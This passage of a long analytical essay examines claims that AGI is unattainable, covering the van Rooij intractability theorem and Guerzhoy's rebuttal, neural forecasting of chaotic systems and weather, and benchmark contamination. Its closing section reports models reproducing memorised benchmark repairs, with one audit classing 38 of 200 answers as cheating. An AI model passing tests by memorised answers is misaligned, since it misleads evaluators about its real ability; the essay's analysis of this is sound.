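In the perfect case a good program exists, so the learner will almost certainly find one that beats chance if it gets enough attempts. If each run has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. In the chance case no such program exists, so none will pass the test. If the learner runs in polynomial time, so does the whole procedure. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no such learner can exist.

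Like most results of this kind, the theorem depends on an unproven conjecture. Because the procedure uses random samples, the theorem needs a slightly stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, which is that even programs that make random choices cannot solve all NP problems quickly. Most computer scientists believe this too.

### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", something that looks like a human mind without being close to one. They reason that developers build their systems with procedures that finish in a reasonable time, or with slower procedures that they cut short. No such procedure solves AI-by-Learning, they argue, so the systems must deviate substantially from human behaviour, and anyone who finds one very human-like has not tested it hard enough.

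They apply the same conclusion to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, since each must handle an unlimited range of situations. They also don't think engineers could build a mind one ability at a time. If engineers could quickly make the parts and quickly fit them together, they could quickly make the whole, which contradicts the theorem.

Van Rooij and colleagues still want psychologists to use computational theories to work out what minds could and could not do. They reject "makeism", their word for the view that building cognition is enough to explain it.

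Some of these conclusions go beyond the mathematics even if one accepts the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues write that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations, but a system can be wrong that often and still be highly accurate. If each situation is described by 1,000 bits, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible situations, and a system that was right in 99 percent of them would still be wrong in about 10²⁹⁹.

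Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, which is hard to believe. Suppose the behaviours are short typed replies. Almost every string of characters is gibberish, so a random choice is practically never human-like. People often say "I don't know", so a program that always typed it would easily beat chance without learning anything. Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard low to make their theorem stronger, but on a natural way of encoding behaviour, a program can meet it without being anything like a mind.

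### Enough data, too many programs

Van Rooij and colleagues say that scaling up would take an astronomical amount of resources, "such as time and number of samples". Guerzhoy reads them as implying that language models, like n-gram models, need exponentially many examples. A standard calculation in learning theory shows that the difficulty does not come from the number of examples.

Let ε and δ now be fixed small numbers, and call a program bad if it is wrong in more than a share ε of cases. A bad program gets one random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, so it gets *N* independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^*N*, which is no more than e^(−ε*N*). There are fewer than 2^(*K*+1) programs of up to *K* bits. The probability that any bad program among them gets all *N* examples right is therefore less than 2^(*K*+1) × e^(−ε*N*). To bring this down to δ, it is enough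 to have

*N* = (1/ε) × ((*K* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

For programs of up to a million bits (125 kilobytes), with ε and δ set to 0.01, the formula gives about 69 million examples. With that many, we can be 99 percent sure that every program within this size limit that fits all the examples will be right on at least 99 percent of new cases.

In the formula, the number of examples that is enough depends on how long a program it takes to describe what people do, not on how many situations are possible. 69 million examples are enough whether there are a thousand possible situations or 10³⁰¹.

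The calculation assumes that the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, which Landgrebe and Smith deny. It also assumes that some program in the class fits the data perfectly. If none does, a similar formula gives about 3.5 billion examples, enough to measure every program's error rate to within one percentage point.

In the original formula, the number of examples grows in proportion to the size of the program. For a program as large as GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters of 16 bits each, it gives about 194 trillion examples. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on roughly 300 billion words and word fragments, yet it can handle many sentences it has never seen. The formula's number is always enough, but a learner whose inductive bias suits its data may need far fewer examples.

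The last assumption is that the learner can find a program that fits the examples. There are about 2^1,000,001 programs of up to a million bits, a number with about 301,000 digits, which is far too many to try one by one. The Ingenia theorem implies that no method can always search much faster than that, even when examples are plentiful and a suitable program exists.

A puzzle with switches shows how different the two problems can be. A panel has 1,000 switches and one light. Some of the switches belong to a secret set, and the light is on only when an odd number of them are up. Somebody sets each switch up or down at random, notes whether the light is on, and repeats this. After about 1,010 rounds, there will almost always be only one set that fits all the results. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets, but nobody has to try them all, because each round gives an equation and a laptop can solve 1,010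 such equations in a moment.

Now suppose the light is faulty and shows the wrong result one time in ten. Four thousand rounds are still enough in principle to identify the right set, because it will agree with about 90 percent of them, while any other set is very unlikely to agree with even 80 percent. But the equations now contradict each other, so the quick method fails, and finding the right set becomes so hard that cryptographers have designed encryption schemes that rely on the difficulty.

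### Arbitrary data and human data

So a search can be hard or easy depending on the pattern behind the data. Guerzhoy's rebuttal relies on this point. It first appeared as a preprint in 2024, then in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem.

Guerzhoy's main objection is that van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D for two different things. When they describe Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of what people do in various situations. In the proof, the learner has to work on the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. They state in the appendix that the learner must succeed "regardless of the distribution". A learner that worked only on human behaviour would be enough for Ingenia, but it would be useless in step 3 of the proof, so its existence would not contradict Hirahara's result.

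According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and colleagues have proved that no fast method can learn every distribution from which a computer can quickly draw samples. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s. Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij and colleagues attach some importance to the quick-sampling condition, since it rules out the most exotic distributions. But the condition still allows data that no human would produce, such as strings of symbols that break every rule of grammar. Human behaviour is much more orderly. A record of people playing chess, for instance, consists almost entirely of legal moves.

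To show that the proof must contain an error, Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in it with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a collection of over a million labelled photographs. The same steps still apply, because the proof uses no facts about people. It would follow that nobody can learn to classify these pictures. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a convolutional network that could. The right category, out of 1,000, was among its five best guesses about 85 percent of the time, compared with half a percent for random guessing.

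Guerzhoy also considers the task of learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. This is easy for pictures of any size, yet the proof would apply to it just as well. The example avoids an objection that a defender of the theorem could raise about ImageNet, which is that its pictures are all of limited size, while intractability is about how the required computation grows as situations get more complex.

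Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one that people make about a problem called SAT. An instance of SAT is a list of conditions such as "Anna or Ben or Carla must come to the party", and the question is whether any guest list satisfies them all. SAT is NP-hard, but there is a fast method if each condition mentions only two people, however many guests there are. So showing that SAT is hard in general doesn't show that a particular list of conditions is hard. Similarly, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard distributions.

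This also undermines their claim that Ingenia's ideal conditions make the theorem a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. They made the task easier by granting perfect data and a low standard, but harder by requiring a method that works on any possible data, and nobody has shown that the resulting task is easier than the real one.

The size limit adds another difficulty that real developers don't face. The proof requires the learner to produce a program of at most *k* bits, because in the chance case a longer program might still predict the data well. A learner that found a good program ten times longer than necessary would therefore fail at AI-by-Learning as van Rooij and colleagues define it, but developers would be happy with it. They often make networks much larger than the task requires, because larger networks tend to be easier to train. Learners of any size would fail on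 cryptographic functions if those are as secure as experts think, but these are again functions that people designed to be unpredictable.

### No free lunch

Van Rooij and colleagues let Ingenia use any learning method, so in a sense they allow every possible inductive bias. But they require each method to work for every distribution, and no single bias works for all distributions. The "no free lunch" theorems describe an extreme version of this problem.

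Suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to every string of three bits. There are eight such strings, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner sees the right answers for six of the strings and has to guess the other two. Four rules still fit, and for each unseen string two of them give 0 and two give 1. If all 256 rules are equally likely, any method of guessing will be right half the time on average.

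The result depends on counting every rule equally, and almost all rules are patternless. With strings of 20 bits there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules, but programs of up to 1,000 bits can express fewer than 2^1,001 of them, so fewer than one rule in 10^315,000 has a description that short. Nearly every rule in the average can only be stored as a long table of answers, and no learner can guess the missing entries.

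The rules people care about are not a random sample of all rules. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar colours, and a verb tends to agree with its subject. A learner that is biased towards such regularities will do well wherever they exist, but the same bias makes it fail on patternless rules, which hardly ever matter. Guerzhoy, citing the philosopher David Hume, argues that whether learning from experience works depends on what our universe happens to be like. Anyone who thinks it can't work for human behaviour must therefore provide evidence about human behaviour.

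Nobody may ever find a suitable bias for AGI, as Guerzhoy allows. But a proof that nobody can would have to address the methods people actually use, because a well-directed search could succeed even if a blind one is hopeless.

### Attempts to repair the proof

To repair the proof, someone would first have to define human behaviour mathematically. Nobody has done this, and the program that always types "I don't know" shows how easily a definition can go wrong.

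Another approach would be to find some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can follow almost any instructions with pen and paper, including instructions for encrypting a message. Someone using a one-time pad, for instance, combines each message with a secret random key of the same length and then throws the key away. No learner could predict the encrypted message from the original message alone.

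Guerzhoy replies that this is hardly an interesting failure, because the difficulty comes from hiding the key. If the data included the person's intermediate steps, or the code for the procedure, the task could become much easier. People could not predict the encrypted message without the key either, so an AGI would not have to do so to match them. Success in AI-by-Learning is an average over all situations, so a few unlearnable ones would make little difference, and the repaired proof would have to show that nearly everything people do is as hard to learn as encryption.

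Van Rooij and Guest do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. They restated the theorem without mentioning the objection in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which warns psychologists against using AI systems in place of human participants. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's news item about the article, van Rooij says that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition".

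The published article makes a slightly milder claim than its draft. The draft said that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition reliably, while the published version says that they cannot "realistically" do so in a way that covers all domains, which is closer to what intractability means. A footnote in the draft already said that such systems might mimic people on narrow, well-defined tasks.

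The remark about the sun still doesn't follow from the theorem, which gives no figures for time or computing resources. A task that takes 2^(*n*/1000) steps is exponential, but at *n* = 10,000 it takes only 1,024 steps. To say how long AGI would take, van Rooij and Guest would need to know how complex human situations are and how fast the required computation grows for human data in particular. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on the forum site GreaterWrong, makes the general point that complexity theory mostly describes how fully general methods behave in the limit. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on gwern.net, objects that people who argue from complexity that AI will be weak ignore constant factors and the possibility of using more resources.

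### The argument from evolution

Most scientists think human intelligence arose through a physical process. Guerzhoy argues that those who also believe producing human-level language is intractable must accept that either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP, as a minority of computer scientists do, than to believe in such an unlikely event.

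A less drastic way out is to deny that producing human-level intelligence is intractable. A general problem can be NP-hard while the case that matters is easy, as with the party guests. Evolution only had to produce some organisms that could cope with life on Earth, not organisms that could learn any distribution.

It may be more plausible than Guerzhoy thinks that intelligence arose through a freak event. He mentions in passing that a selection effect could explain it, but still considers the choice clear. If intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion trillion, everyone who wondered about its origins would still live on a planet where it had. Our existence shows that intelligence is physically possible, but it is weak evidence that a similar process would usually produce it.

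Even if intelligence was likely to evolve, that wouldn't show that engineers can get it from data. Evolution took about four billion years and involved an enormous number of organisms. Ingenia starts with a record of human behaviour and tries to imitate it, whereas natural selection had no such record and kept whatever survived and reproduced. Someone could therefore accept the biological account of human origins and still think that training a network on text will fail. However, Ingenia's data contain much that natural selection had to arrive at by trial and error, such as working examples of language and reasoning.

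A child learns to talk, reason and deal with new situations within a few years, from far fewer words than a language model is trained on. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the child starts with a human brain, which already favours the right patterns. But then a suitable inductive bias exists, and much of it must be inherited through a genome that would fit in about 750 megabytes.

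## Neural networks trained on chaotic systems and the weather

Nobody has a complete mathematical description of human behaviour, so it is hard to check how much of it a network could learn. Chaotic equations are easier to study, because researchers can generate unlimited data from them and compare a trained network's predictions with the correct values. The weather is harder to study than these equations, but forecasters have decades of measurements and can check their forecasts every day. The atmosphere also has several of the properties that Landgrebe and Smith say make complex systems impossible to model adequately.

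### What networks can represent

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved versions of the universal approximation theorem. It applies to networks with a single layer of units between input and output:

*g*(*x*) = *C* σ(*Ax* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of input numbers, *A*, *b* and *C* contain the adjustable settings, and σ is the simple function that each unit applies to its total. If σ is continuous and not a polynomial, then for any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded region and any margin of error ε, some network of this form satisfies |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| < ε everywhere in the region. A polynomial σ doesn't work because adding up quadratics, for example, only gives another quadratic or something simpler.

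A simple example uses units that behave like steps, giving 0 below some threshold and 1 above it. Adding such units together makes a staircase, and about 50 small steps can follow the curve *y* = *x*² between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.01. With more inputs, this method soon needs a huge number of units. A grid with ten points along each of 100 inputs has 10¹⁰⁰ points, and the theorem puts no limit on how many units a network may need.

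Ken-ichi Funahashi and Yuichi Nakamura extended the result to dynamical systems in 1993. They proved that a recurrent network, whose units feed their outputs back into the network and give it a state that changes over time, can follow a dynamical system's path as closely as desired for any finite period. The limit to a finite period matters in a chaotic system because any small difference between the network's rule and the true one grows exponentially. To stay close for twice as long, a network accurate to one part in a million would need to be accurate to about one part in a trillion.

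Landgrebe and Smith accept the universal approximation theorem but point out three limits. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training on finite data will find them. It covers only fixed functions on bounded regions, whereas living things face surroundings that keep changing. It also assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, which they doubt for non-ergodic systems.

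They are right about training, but whether a stable function exists depends on what counts as the input. If somebody answers the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday, no function from questions to answers fits both days, but a function that also takes in what happened in between might. If a system obeys fixed physical laws, its complete state and surroundings determine what it does next, or at least the probabilities. The relation between the few things somebody has measured and what follows can still change. Boundedness is a smaller problem, since temperatures and the voltages of neurons stay within limits, but in practice training data cover only part of the region within those limits.

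Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved in 2022 that for some problems, accurate and stable networks exist but no algorithm can find their weights, however much data it has. A network is stable if a small change to its input changes its output only slightly. For any whole number *K* above 2, there are problems where no training algorithm can produce a network accurate to *K* digits with a probability above one half. An algorithm can reach *K* − 1 digits on these problems, but only if it can use an unlimited amount of data. It needs only a few examples to reach *K* − 2 digits.

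*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) addresses the same question, whether an algorithm can compute a network that provably exists. The algorithm can read the training data to any desired precision, but never exactly. For example, suppose a program has to put all of a network's weight on whichever of two connections has the smaller penalty, and may choose either if the penalties are equal. Given two equal penalties, it must stop reading decimals at some point, perhaps after 40 places, and choose the left connection. But then it would also choose the left one if the right one's penalty were smaller in the 41st place, which would be wrong. Splitting the weight evenly misplaces at most half of it, so the program can always give a rough answer, though not always an exact one.

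Like the Ingenia theorem, this result shows that some problems are hard, but nobody has shown that imitating human behaviour is one of them. The result matters most where an answer must be correct to many digits, and people rarely give answers that precise.

### How far ahead anyone can predict

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published the best-known chaotic system in 1963, as a simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

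d*x*/d*t* = 10(*y* − *x*)

d*y*/d*t* = *x*(28 − *z*) − *y*

d*z*/d*t* = *xy* − 8*z*/3

The number *x* describes how fast and in which direction the fluid turns, while *y* and *z* describe temperature differences. The fluid switches direction at irregular times.

A small error in the starting state grows on average like *e*^(λ*t*), where λ is the system's largest Lyapunov exponent. For the Lorenz system it is about 0.906. If the starting error is ε and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches δ, the forecast lasts for roughly

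*T* = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε)

An error of one millionth therefore grows to one after 13.8/0.906, or about 15 time units. Measuring the starting state a million times more precisely only doubles this to about 30. Forecasting 100 time units ahead would require a starting error smaller than one part in 10³⁹.

This limit applies to the exact equations as much as to a neural network. In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) combines it with Gödel's theorem to argue that no computable agent can work out its own forecasting limit for every possible chaotic environment. Ganguly only sketches a proof, and even a full proof would leave open whether an agent could find its limit in the environments it actually meets. Forecasters find theirs by checking old forecasts.

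Some properties of the Lorenz system can be predicted indefinitely far ahead. The equations stay the same if *x* and *y* both change sign, so in the long run the fluid spends half its time turning each way. Nobody can predict which way it will be turning at time 100, but a good model will reproduce the proportions, the typical speeds and the usual pattern of switches. Researchers call these long-run statistics the system's "climate". The climate is the more relevant target for building another intelligent mind, as opposed to copying a particular person.

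### Learning chaos from data

Reservoir computing is a way to train a recurrent network with little computation. The connections inside the network are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the weights that turn the network's state into an output. In *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents*, Pathak, Lu and colleagues (2017) trained 300-unit networks of this kind on 5,000 consecutive states of the Lorenz system to predict the next state, without giving them the system's equations. They then fed each prediction back in as the next input, so the networks ran without further data.

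Two of these networks differed only in the strength of their internal connections, and both forecast well at first. One diverged from the true path after about 7 time units but kept moving like the Lorenz system. Its largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.90, against 0.91 for the real system. The other settled into a repeating cycle with an exponent of 0.01, so it was no longer chaotic. Even the better network was wrong about how quickly neighbouring paths converge in one direction, which leaves very little trace in the data.

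A year later, Pathak, Hunt and colleagues (2018) tried to predict a much larger system in *Model-Free Prediction of Large Spatiotemporally Chaotic Systems from Data*. They used the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, which can describe an unsteady flame front. Its state is a whole curve instead of three numbers. They tracked the curve at 512 points and divided these among 64 networks of 5,000 units. Each network predicted the values at eight adjacent points, using the values at those points and six more on either side.

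The forecast stayed close for about 8 Lyapunov times. A small error grows about 2.7-fold in one Lyapunov time (1/λ), and so about 3,000-fold in eight. The team also ran the true equation from the same slightly inaccurate starting point as the networks, and that forecast lasted only a little longer. This suggests that the networks' forecast eventually failed mostly because chaos amplified the starting error, rather than because of flaws in what they had learned. On a system eight times as large, 512 networks did about as well.

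The method works because each point on the curve directly affects only its neighbours, and the researchers built this fact into the design. When the equation was the same everywhere, they could also save a lot of work by training one network and using copies of it for all 64 places. This relied on the inductive bias that every place follows the same rule, which was wrong once they made conditions vary slightly along the curve. The copies then failed, and each network needed its own training.

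Forecasts have since become somewhat longer. *Improving the prediction of spatio-temporal chaos by combining parallel reservoir computing* (2025) reports forecasts of about 10 Lyapunov times on the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Reservoir Computing* (2026) reports that a new design reached 11.9 Lyapunov times on a small version of the equation, compared with 2.4 for an ordinary reservoir, and about 9 on a large version. These gains are bigger than they look because each additional Lyapunov time requires errors 2.7 times smaller.

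### Forecasting unfamiliar systems

All of these networks needed new training for every new system. In *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025) trained one small model, DynaMix, on simulations of 34 systems and tested it on 54 others. In the main test, DynaMix received 2,000 steps of an unfamiliar system and had to generate the next 10,000 without further training.

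On the Lorenz system, DynaMix's continuation had a Lyapunov exponent of 0.96, compared with the true value of 0.87 that Hemmer and Durstewitz estimated from data. The continuation from Chronos, a much larger general forecasting model from Amazon, had an exponent of 0.02 because it kept repeating part of the data it had just seen. On human brain scans, DynaMix's average error was about half that of Chronos. On electrical recordings from the scalp, the two models' errors were almost equal, but DynaMix's output had much more realistic long-run statistics. Chronos was better at forecasting car traffic.

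In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained a model of the same name on about 20,000 new chaotic systems, which they made by randomly altering and combining 129 known ones and keeping the results that passed a series of tests for chaos. Panda forecast 9,300 unfamiliar systems more accurately than competing models, including Chronos and DynaMix. Drawing the same amount of training data from more systems improved its forecasts of unfamiliar ones. Panda could even forecast the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation for a while, although it had trained only on systems with a few variables. Over long periods, Panda's forecasts drift towards the average.

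These results count against the idea that a model must fail on any system that was missing from its training data. But the tests left out the cases that worry Landgrebe and Smith most. Lai and colleagues discarded systems whose statistics change over time, and Hemmer and Durstewitz report that such changes cause severe difficulties for DynaMix.

It also turns out that a model needs very little knowledge to do well on these tests. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, simplified DynaMix until they had a rule they call DynaBase, with only two adjustable numbers. In its simplest form it has just one, α:

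*z*ₜ₊₁ = *c*ₛ₊₁ + α(*z*ₜ − *c*ₛ)

Here *z*ₜ is the current state of the forecast, *c*ₛ is the most similar state in the data the model has seen, and *c*ₛ₊₁ is the state that came next. If α is 0, the forecast repeats what happened last time. If α is 1, the forecast stays a constant distance from the old path. If α is slightly above 1, the distance grows until another part of the record becomes the closest match, and this can produce chaos.

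DynaBase did about as well as DynaMix, but this depended on how Hemmer and colleagues chose its parameters. When they minimised the error of the next step, α usually came out below 1 and the chaos disappeared. When they matched the long-run statistics, α was about 1.01 for most systems, and the forecasts' Lyapunov exponents had a correlation of 0.90 with the true ones, compared with 0.18 when they minimised the next-step error. This helps explain why forecasting models such as Chronos, which developers train on short-term prediction, lose the chaos.

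A rule this simple contains almost no information about the system it forecasts. Its forecasts come almost entirely from the data it has just received, which is enough because these systems keep returning to states very similar to earlier ones. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that conversations don't necessarily do the same.

### Behaviour missing from the record

Under the same conditions, some neurons can either rest or fire regularly, depending on the state they start in. Someone who records only the resting state may not discover that the cell can fire. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, studied systems like this, which have several lasting patterns of behaviour, each reached from its own set of starting states. They proved that a general-purpose network without suitable built-in assumptions about a system's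 structure will generally fail to learn patterns missing from its training data. The error is proportional to the size of the set of starting states that lead to the missing pattern.

This is a precise version of Landgrebe and Smith's worry. A system with two such patterns is non-ergodic, like the person who picks one of two bent coins, and the learner has seen only one coin. The proof also shows that recordings of both patterns, or built-in knowledge of how the system works, would help. If there is only one lasting pattern, a single long recording can be enough, even if the pattern is chaotic.

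Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026), in *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, tested whether networks can predict a change that is absent from their training data. One of their test systems models a food chain in which a consumer eats plants and a predator eats the consumer. A number *K* sets how much plant life the environment can support. If *K* is below 0.99976, the populations fluctuate chaotically forever. Above that value, they fluctuate for a while before the predator dies out.

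The researchers trained networks at *K* = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, where no collapse happens, and gave them the value of *K* as an extra input. They then raised *K* step by step and recorded when each network first predicted a collapse. They trained 50 networks of each kind and ran each one from 20 starting points. The reservoir networks always predicted a collapse, on average at *K* = 0.99986, almost exactly the right value. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, predicted one in only 38 percent of runs, on average not until *K* = 1.15. A variant that received *K* in a slightly different way never predicted one. Transformers hardly ever predicted the collapse of a simulated power grid and never predicted the collapse of a laser system.

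Yet the transformers had about a thousand times as many adjustable weights and had trained on far more data. Zhai and colleagues suggest that reservoirs did better because a reservoir is itself a dynamical system, whose behaviour can change abruptly as *K* rises, while a transformer learns to continue familiar patterns. They offer this as a heuristic explanation and leave open whether larger transformers with more varied training would succeed. The test was also easier than real forecasting, because the models were given the exact value of *K*, which ecologists don't have. Still, the reservoirs predicted a kind of behaviour that was absent from all their training data, so distribution shift does not always prevent a model from predicting correctly.

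### Neural weather forecasts

Traditional weather forecasts start from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and use the equations of physics to calculate what comes next. Neural weather models learn this step from several decades of past weather. They predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then use that prediction as the input for the next one.

Google DeepMind trained its GenCast model on weather from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on 2019. GenCast produces many possible forecasts for the next 15 days, so users can see how likely each outcome is. In results published in December 2024, it beat the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, widely considered the best in the world, on 97 percent of 1,320 measures. Each measure combined a quantity such as temperature, a height in the atmosphere and a number of days ahead.

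The European Centre began running its own neural model daily in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one, and reported that the neural model was up to 20 percent better on some measures. The US weather agency NOAA followed in December 2025 with a model based on DeepMind's GraphCast. This model needs about 0.3 percent of the computing power of NOAA's main physics-based model and predicts the paths of tropical storms better, though its first version predicted their strength less well.

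These systems still depend on physics. They train on reconstructions of past weather, which scientists make by combining measurements with a physics-based model. Forecasters estimate the starting state for each new forecast in much the same way.

Record-breaking weather is a harder test, because the training data contain nothing as extreme for that place. In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang, Sebastian Engelke and colleagues compared GraphCast and two other neural models with the European Centre's physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model had smaller errors at nearly all forecast lengths. The neural models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their temperature errors grew with the margin over the previous record.

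In another 2025 experiment, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained the neural weather model FourCastNet without tropical storms of categories 3 to 5, then tested it on storms of category 5, the strongest. It forecast ordinary weather as well as before but could not forecast these storms accurately, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. When the team removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model had some success with the strongest storms there, because it could apply what it had learned about storms in other parts of the world.

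The neural models in both studies date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones may do better. Physics-based models have an advantage here because the same equations hold for weak winds and for winds stronger than any on record.

A neural model can forecast well and still misrepresent chaos. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig tested Huawei's Pangu-Weather model by slightly changing its starting state. Changes about the size of a typical measurement error grew realistically. Much smaller changes should grow very quickly at first, but in Pangu-Weather they did not. Someone who relied on the model alone would wrongly conclude that better measurements could extend weather forecasts without limit.

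### Is a brain like the weather?

The claim that "nobody can model a complex system" is false if it means that nobody can build a useful model of one, because weather models are useful. Landgrebe and Smith allow for partial models and deny only that a model could capture "the total behaviour" of such a system. No weather model captures the atmosphere's total behaviour, but forecasters can still measure how many days ahead each model is useful and which kinds of storm it gets wrong. This doesn't settle whether anyone can obtain a good enough model of a brain.

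In some ways the brain looks harder to model than the weather. Weather models had decades of global records to learn from, and a physics-based model to fill in the gaps. Nobody has ever recorded all the neurons in a human brain at once, and *Artificial intelligence as a surrogate brain* also warns that several different models may fit the existing recordings equally well. The air follows the same laws every day, but brains change as they learn, so a model of somebody's brain would have to include how it changes.

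In other ways the brain may be easier to model. Unlike a storm, a brain has to keep its owner alive despite noise, tiredness and the steady loss of cells. To do that reliably, it probably can't depend on every detail of its state, so a model could leave out the details that make no difference. A language model doesn't need recordings of neurons. The closest equivalent of the test with the missing storms is to give it problems unlike any in its training data.

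## AI systems tested on problems absent from their training data

In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith predicted that tests will show machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material", if evaluators keep the tests out of the training data, constantly renew them and stop developers from optimising for them. Tokens are the words or parts of words that language models read and write.

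In their formal argument, Landgrebe and Smith claim only that success is not guaranteed. Here they go further by predicting failure, which people can test.

### The case against benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers announce new models with tables of benchmark scores, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that these scores do not show general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software, using 2,294 real faults from open-source projects. The model receives a fault report and the faulty code, and it succeeds if its repair passes hidden tests that the project's own programmers wrote. In 2024 OpenAI asked engineers to select 500 problems that looked fair, and this selection, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure.

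OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. One hidden test required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. Another problem's description covered one fault, but its tests checked repairs to three.

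Flaws like these make scores too low because the tests reject good repairs, but contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, makes them too high. OpenAI looked for contamination in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that each could reproduce some of the problems or repairs from memory. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini reproduced the repair, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a setting that was missing from the task description but explained in the software's release notes.

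About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set, are flawed. A model with no inside knowledge of the test could therefore hardly score above 84 percent. The best models had already reached 80.9 percent, and nobody can tell how much of that score came from skill.

OpenAI recommended a harder test. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes the test, in which the average repair takes 107 lines of code across four files. When it came out, models that had scored over 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified scored about 23 percent on it. Landgrebe and Smith consider this contrast striking, though they grant that harder tasks explain part of it.

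The 23 percent came from 731 tasks in public code, under licences that discourage companies from training on it, and not from private code as they also imply. Scale Labs has a separate set of 276 tasks from startups' private code. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7 percent on the public tasks and 17.8 percent on the private ones, while GPT-5 scored 23.1 percent and 14.9 percent. These gaps are a better guide than the drop from 70 percent to how much contamination might have raised scores, although the private code may also be more difficult.

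Scores on the public tasks then rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. By November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 89.9 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 93.0 percent, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro*. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the company's recommendation of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test accepted only two. Another audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks are unsolvable.

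A score of 93 percent on such a test is suspicious. Some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete repairs, and a model can sometimes guess a project's conventions, but memorisation probably accounts for some of the rest. Endor Labs, a software security company, ran its own test on an earlier model, Fable 5. It classed 38 of 200 answers as cheating, nearly always because the model had memorised a published repair.

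Landgrebe and Smith are therefore right to distrust this benchmark. Yet models have improved on the private code too. Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 47.1 percent on private code in June 2026, over two and a half times the best score when the benchmark was released and about five percentage points below the same model's public score. The gap was far larger for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which scored 23.4 percent on private code and 45.9 percent on public code. Snorkel AI (2026) refreshed its own coding benchmark in July and found that Claude Opus 5 solved 62.1 percent of the tasks at the first attempt, 40 percent more than the model before it.

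Multiple-choice tests of knowledge have similar problems. Landgrebe and Smith cite an experiment in which researchers hid one of the wrong options from commercial models. Some models could still guess it, which is hard to explain unless those models had seen the question before. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a review that covered 55 studies and concluded that no method of detecting contamination works reliably.

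Chatbot Arena uses visitors' own questions instead of a fixed set. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best result raises the score even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 such versions each receive a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Landgrebe and Smith add that votes reward persuasive answers, and that AI systems used as judges favour long answers with many citations.

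They see all of this as an instance of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart first observed in monetary policy: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. A benchmark is useful only while its scores correlate with the ability people care about, and developers weaken that correlation when they optimise for the scores.

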